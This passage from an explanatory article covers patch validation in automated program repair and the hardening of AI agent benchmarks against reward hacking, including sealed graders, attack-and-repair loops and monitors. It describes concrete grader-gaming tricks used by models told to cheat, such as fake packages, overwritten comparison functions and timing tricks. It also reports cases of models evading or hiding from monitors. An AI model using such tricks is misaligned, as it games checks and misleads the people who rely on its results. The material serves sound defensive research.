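| `space > width + 2` | Writes past the buffer | (already discarded) |
| `space < width + 4` (correct) | Refuses | Continues |
| `space < width + 5` | Refuses | Refuses a valid image |

An ordinary fuzzer would throw away the first input because it reaches no new code. Fix2Fit keeps and varies it, which can lead to the second input. The two remaining patches behave differently on that input, but neither crashes, so Fix2Fit cannot determine which is right.

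Gao and colleagues also tried guiding the fuzzer by the number of patches that crash. A crash may require one exact value, such as a divisor of zero, so a near miss gives the fuzzer little guidance. Guiding it by disagreements eliminated a larger share of patches in five of six projects, though by no more than five percentage points, and the same share in the sixth.

The experiments covered 81 defects in projects that each had only 3 to 23 developer tests. The share of plausible patches that Fix2Fit discarded in 24 hours ranged from 28% for Libarchive to 95% for Libchewing. For FFmpeg, Fix2Fit discarded 61%, while the widely used fuzzer AFL discarded 52%. Of the patches that Fix2Fit kept, 96.3% survived all the inputs generated by Fix2Fit and two other fuzzers, compared with 85.4% of the patches that AFL kept.

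A patch that rejects every image never crashes in this code, so Fix2Fit keeps it. A restriction would help here, since the last of the seven anti-patterns forbids conditions that are always true. Gao and colleagues suggest combining Fix2Fit with the anti-patterns but did not try it.

Disagreements among patches also show which inputs are worth asking a person about. Gao and colleagues estimate that knowing the right outputs for five to ten well-chosen inputs would eliminate up to 93% of the plausible patches. This assumes that each answer rules out all but one of the groups of patches that the input separates.

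### Why a smaller space makes these inputs cheaper to find

All of Fix2Fit's patches for a defect change a single expression, so the fuzzer has one line to reach, and one run can show how all the patches differ there. Gao and colleagues tested only one-line fixes. They say the method could handle longer ones, but this could "blow up the search space".

With a smaller search space, fewer answers are also needed, as in the earlier example of functions that return yes from some threshold upwards. Disagreements between candidates help to choose which answers to ask for. If the candidates for the FFmpeg defect are the eight conditions from `space < width + 4` to `space < width + 11`, the correct result for one input in the middle of this range rules out half of them.

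### Attacking and repairing a sealed grader

For tasks given to language models, developers can have one model attack the tests and another repair them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how many tasks need this. They had three frontier models attempt 1,968 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks, trying to pass each task's checks without doing the task or seeing the checks. A judge model classed 3,632 of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks, across 323 of the tasks (16%). The researchers read the hacks for 49 of these tasks and found no mistakes by the judge.

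Two papers report the same 3,632 hacks but different numbers of hackable tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives 331, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives 409 of 1,860, or 22%.

Many tasks had more than one weakness. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process, and others replaced the program that lists screen sizes with a script that prints the expected three. A check that blocks one of these tricks still allows the other two.

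Zeng and colleagues combine repeated attack and repair with a restriction on what reaches the grader:

1. Seal the grader. The harness runs the reference solution once and notes which files it changes. From then on, it copies only the listed files from an agent's machine to a fresh one, where the tests run.
2. Check that a model can still solve the task. If it can't, leave the task out.
3. Attack. A model reads the tests and gets up to three attempts to pass them without doing the task. Another model decides whether a passing attempt was a hack.
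4. Repair. A third model changes the tests, the list of files or the environment to block the hack.
5. Check that the repair still accepts correct work. If it doesn't, undo it and try again with the reason for the failure.
6. Attack the repaired version. Stop when the attacks fail or after 15 rounds.

The same fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attacked and repaired 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. Stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

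| | Original | Sealed | Sealed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of known tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the tests in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Sealing and repair each contribute. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without sealing the grader, 33.3% of the unaided attacks succeeded. If sealing and repair worked independently, the earlier odds formula would predict 14.3% with both, close to the measured 12.1%. Of the known tricks, only 5.2% succeeded against both, much less than the roughly 16% that independence predicts. These tricks mostly replace programs that the grader uses, such as Python, and 82.0% of them still worked when the loop ran without the seal.

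A bug-fixing task for Astropy shows how the two responses work together. The sealed harness still copied the whole project folder, so an agent could submit its own version of the tests. The loop limited the copying to the file that needed fixing and added tests that the agent could not replace. But the tests still ran the submitted code, and the attacker used that code to disable the NumPy function that compares results. The repair model then wrote its own comparison function, but the attacker overwrote that too. The final version built the comparison into each test and checked that every test had run. Opus 5 then failed in all three of its attacks, even though it could see the tests.

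The 12.1% comes from attacks by an agent that was told to cheat, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat during ordinary work. The researchers also chose tasks that the weak model could both solve and hack. On 155 tasks from another collection, SETA, the same method reduced Opus 5's unaided success only from 90.1% to 35.1%. Nobody has yet measured the effect of training a model on the repaired tasks.

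### Checking that repairs accept correct work

The loop that Zhong and colleagues described in June checked each repair only by having a model solve the repaired task. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the loop reduced a stronger model's attack success from 39% to 17%, but honest success also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, which required debugging a logistic regression program, a repair compared intermediate results with those of the reference solution and so also rejected correct programs that used a slightly different formula.

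In experiments on KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, the researchers saved effort by checking repairs only against the reference solution. That solution never calls `load_inline`, the function that the task instructions tell agents to use for their own code, so the repairs passed the check even though they blocked the function. In the final version no attack succeeded, but no honest attempt passed either. Once the researchers showed the repair model an honest solution that failed, it relaxed two of the defences. Honest attempts then passed more than 90% of the time for both models tested, and the attacks still failed.

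Zeng and colleagues put three checks on each repair:

- A model reviews the change and rejects it if it weakens a real check or alters what the task requires.
- The harness runs all the correct solutions it has saved, and each must pass.
- A model that has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution attempts the task again. If it passes, the harness saves its solution for later rounds.

The last check caught a mistake in a task to write an image classifier. A repair had shortened the list of copied files, and all 11 saved solutions still passed. The new attempt failed because it put part of its program in `cli_tool.py`, which was no longer on the list. The repair model added the file back to the list and kept the rest of its defence.

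Without any of the three checks, honest attempts by Opus 5 passed 71.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% with all three. Unaided attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 12.1%, so a developer who measured only attacks would have preferred the version without checks. But in that version, all three honest attempts failed on 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with 2 when the checks were in place. Training on those 27 tasks would favour any shortcut that still passed.

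### Judging how the agent got there

A sealed grader cannot distinguish a fix the agent wrote from one it copied. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor for Qwen that addresses this by evaluating the agent's actions as well as its patch. The monitor enforces a restriction through the reward instead of making the forbidden action impossible.

During training, the system records the agent's commands, network use, file access and edits. The monitor compares this record with a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as opening the original fix or searching for its commit. Each entry lists the evidence to look for, what the agent could gain and how to respond. If an attempt matches an entry, training subtracts a penalty from its reward.

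The developers extend the list of shortcuts as the model changes. At intervals, a reviewing model reads a sample of new attempts, mainly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The developers then add any new shortcut that keeps appearing and use the longer list in the next stage of training.

*The Verification Horizon* compares models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The table gives the averages, and its last row adds the two above it.

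| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Late in training, that model's clean passes fell sharply, while its overall pass rate could stay high.

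However, the monitor used to train the model also determines which passes count as clean. Any shortcut not on its list counts as honest work, so the true rate of hacked passes could be well above 0.6%. The monitor may also have flagged some honest attempts, in which case part of the rise in clean passes may come from the model avoiding harmless actions that used to trigger it. A separate review of a random sample of passes, by people or a different monitor, would help to settle both questions.

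An experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a measurement can be. A model had to combine given numbers into a sum that reached a target, and it also returned the function that checked its answer. It could cheat in three ways, but the monitor recognized only one, returning a check that always passes. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped using that method, but in about 26% of its attempts it instead removed the rule that each number may appear only once. The monitor did not detect this, so the measured rate of cheating fell to zero.

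A penalty can also teach a model to hide what it does. For example, a small Qwen model learned to surround its cheating with innocent-looking explanations (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*).

### An invented task, step by step

In an invented task, a program for booking meeting rooms has a function that decides whether two bookings clash. The issue reads: "A meeting from 10 to 11 blocks the room for a meeting from 11 to 12."

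```
def clash(start1, end1, start2, end2):
    return start1 <= end2 and start2 <= end1
```

The reference fix changes both `<=` signs to `<`. The three hidden tests check that `clash(10, 11, 11, 12)` is false, `clash(10, 12, 11, 13)` is true, and `clash(9, 10, 14, 15)` is false.

**The first step is to put the grader out of the agent's reach.** The harness copies `bookings.py` from the agent's machine to a fresh copy of the project, runs the function there in a separate process, and compares the printed answers with the correct ones. This comes first because the later steps rely on test results, which mean little if the agent can change the test script.

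To confirm that a correct answer is reachable, the developers have several models attempt the task from the issue alone, and they read the solutions. One correct attempt fails because it moves the comparison into a new file, `intervals.py`, and the harness copies only `bookings.py`. The developers change the harness to copy new files in the project too. Another correct attempt replaces the comparison with `max(start1, start2) < min(end1, end2)`. The developers save both solutions.

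This step comes before any new tests because stronger tests cannot supply a missing answer. In the GenProg rerun, the tool found no patches with better tests. In training, if the model never solves a task honestly, only shortcuts can earn reward on it. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training can reduce reward hacking.

Two wrong patches from the attempts pass all three tests. One changes only the second `<=`, and the other returns `start1 < start2 < end1`. To strengthen the tests, the developers look for inputs on which these patches disagree with the correct ones.

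| Patch | `clash(11, 12, 10, 11)` | `clash(11, 13, 10, 12)` |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fix | False | True |
| Only the second `<=` changed | True (wrong) | True |
| `start1 < start2 < end1` | False | False (wrong) |

Both patches go wrong when the later booking comes first. The order should not matter, so the developers add a test that generates random pairs of bookings and checks that swapping them gives the same answer. They don't need to know the correct answer for any pair. The new test rejects both wrong patches and accepts the reference fix, so it passes the two-sided check. It also accepts the two saved solutions.

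A third wrong patch treats 11 o'clock as a special case in both orders, so swapping the bookings does not expose it. The developers add `clash(14, 15, 15, 16)`, which must be false according to the issue.

Not every disagreement should become a test. For a booking from 10 to 10 and another from 9 to 11, the reference fix reports a clash and the version with `max` and `min` does not. The issue doesn't cover zero-length bookings, so a test based on the reference fix would reject a reasonable solution unless the developers first added a rule for such bookings to the issue.

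Restrictions should cover only actions that are never part of honest work. In one attempt, the agent finds the project's website and copies the published fix. No test can detect the copying, so the developers block the website and have a monitor penalize other attempts to retrieve the fix.

The developers don't penalize every use of `git log`, because a programmer may use it to find out why someone chose `<=`. They also let the agent create test files. *The Verification Horizon* lists an agent's new test file for Django as a possible case of tampering, but the agent had created the file to reproduce the bug, which is ordinary practice. This step comes last because the developers can now check each proposed ban against records of honest attempts and drop it if it would have blocked honest work.

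### Where this order fails

This order can mislead developers if the published fix is still available during the second step. A model might copy the fix, and the developers would conclude that the task is solvable even if the issue leaves out something essential. They should therefore remove later commits and other known copies of the fix before anyone attempts the task. Doing so rarely hinders legitimate attempts, so there is no reason to wait until the last step.

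The steps also have to be repeated. The KernelBench tasks were solvable at the start but became unsolvable during repair. After each change to the tests, the saved solutions and at least one new attempt need to pass. During training, developers need to keep collecting wrong answers because the model changes.

For some tasks, the grader cannot be fully isolated from the code it grades. To measure the speed of a KernelBench solution, the grader has to run it. In one task from the study by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker returned correct results when the grader checked them and zeros when it measured the time. After a repair to the grader, the attacker computed the correct result once and reused it. The next repair supplied new input for every run, and the attacker then failed three times, which ended the loop. Opus 5 still got past this grader by doing the calculation on the main processor,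 because the grader timed only the graphics processor.

Other tasks have no adequate test. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Zhong and colleagues point out that, from inside the task's container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. More attacks and repairs cannot help, so developers have to give the grader access to the underlying disk or drop the task.

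The second step can also discard good tasks. Both hacker-fixer studies left out tasks that their solving model could not complete, and some of these may have been fair but too hard for the model. A stronger model or a person could confirm that such a task can be solved, and developers could then keep it for later.

Finally, the same action can be honest in one attempt and a shortcut in another. An agent may install a newer version of a package because its own fix depends on that version, or because that version contains the published fix. A ban on installing packages would block both. Developers can provide the packages that honest solutions need, as MiMo's developers do, but they have to know in advance which packages to include. Otherwise they need a monitor to judge each case from the agent's record, and the monitor will sometimes be wrong.
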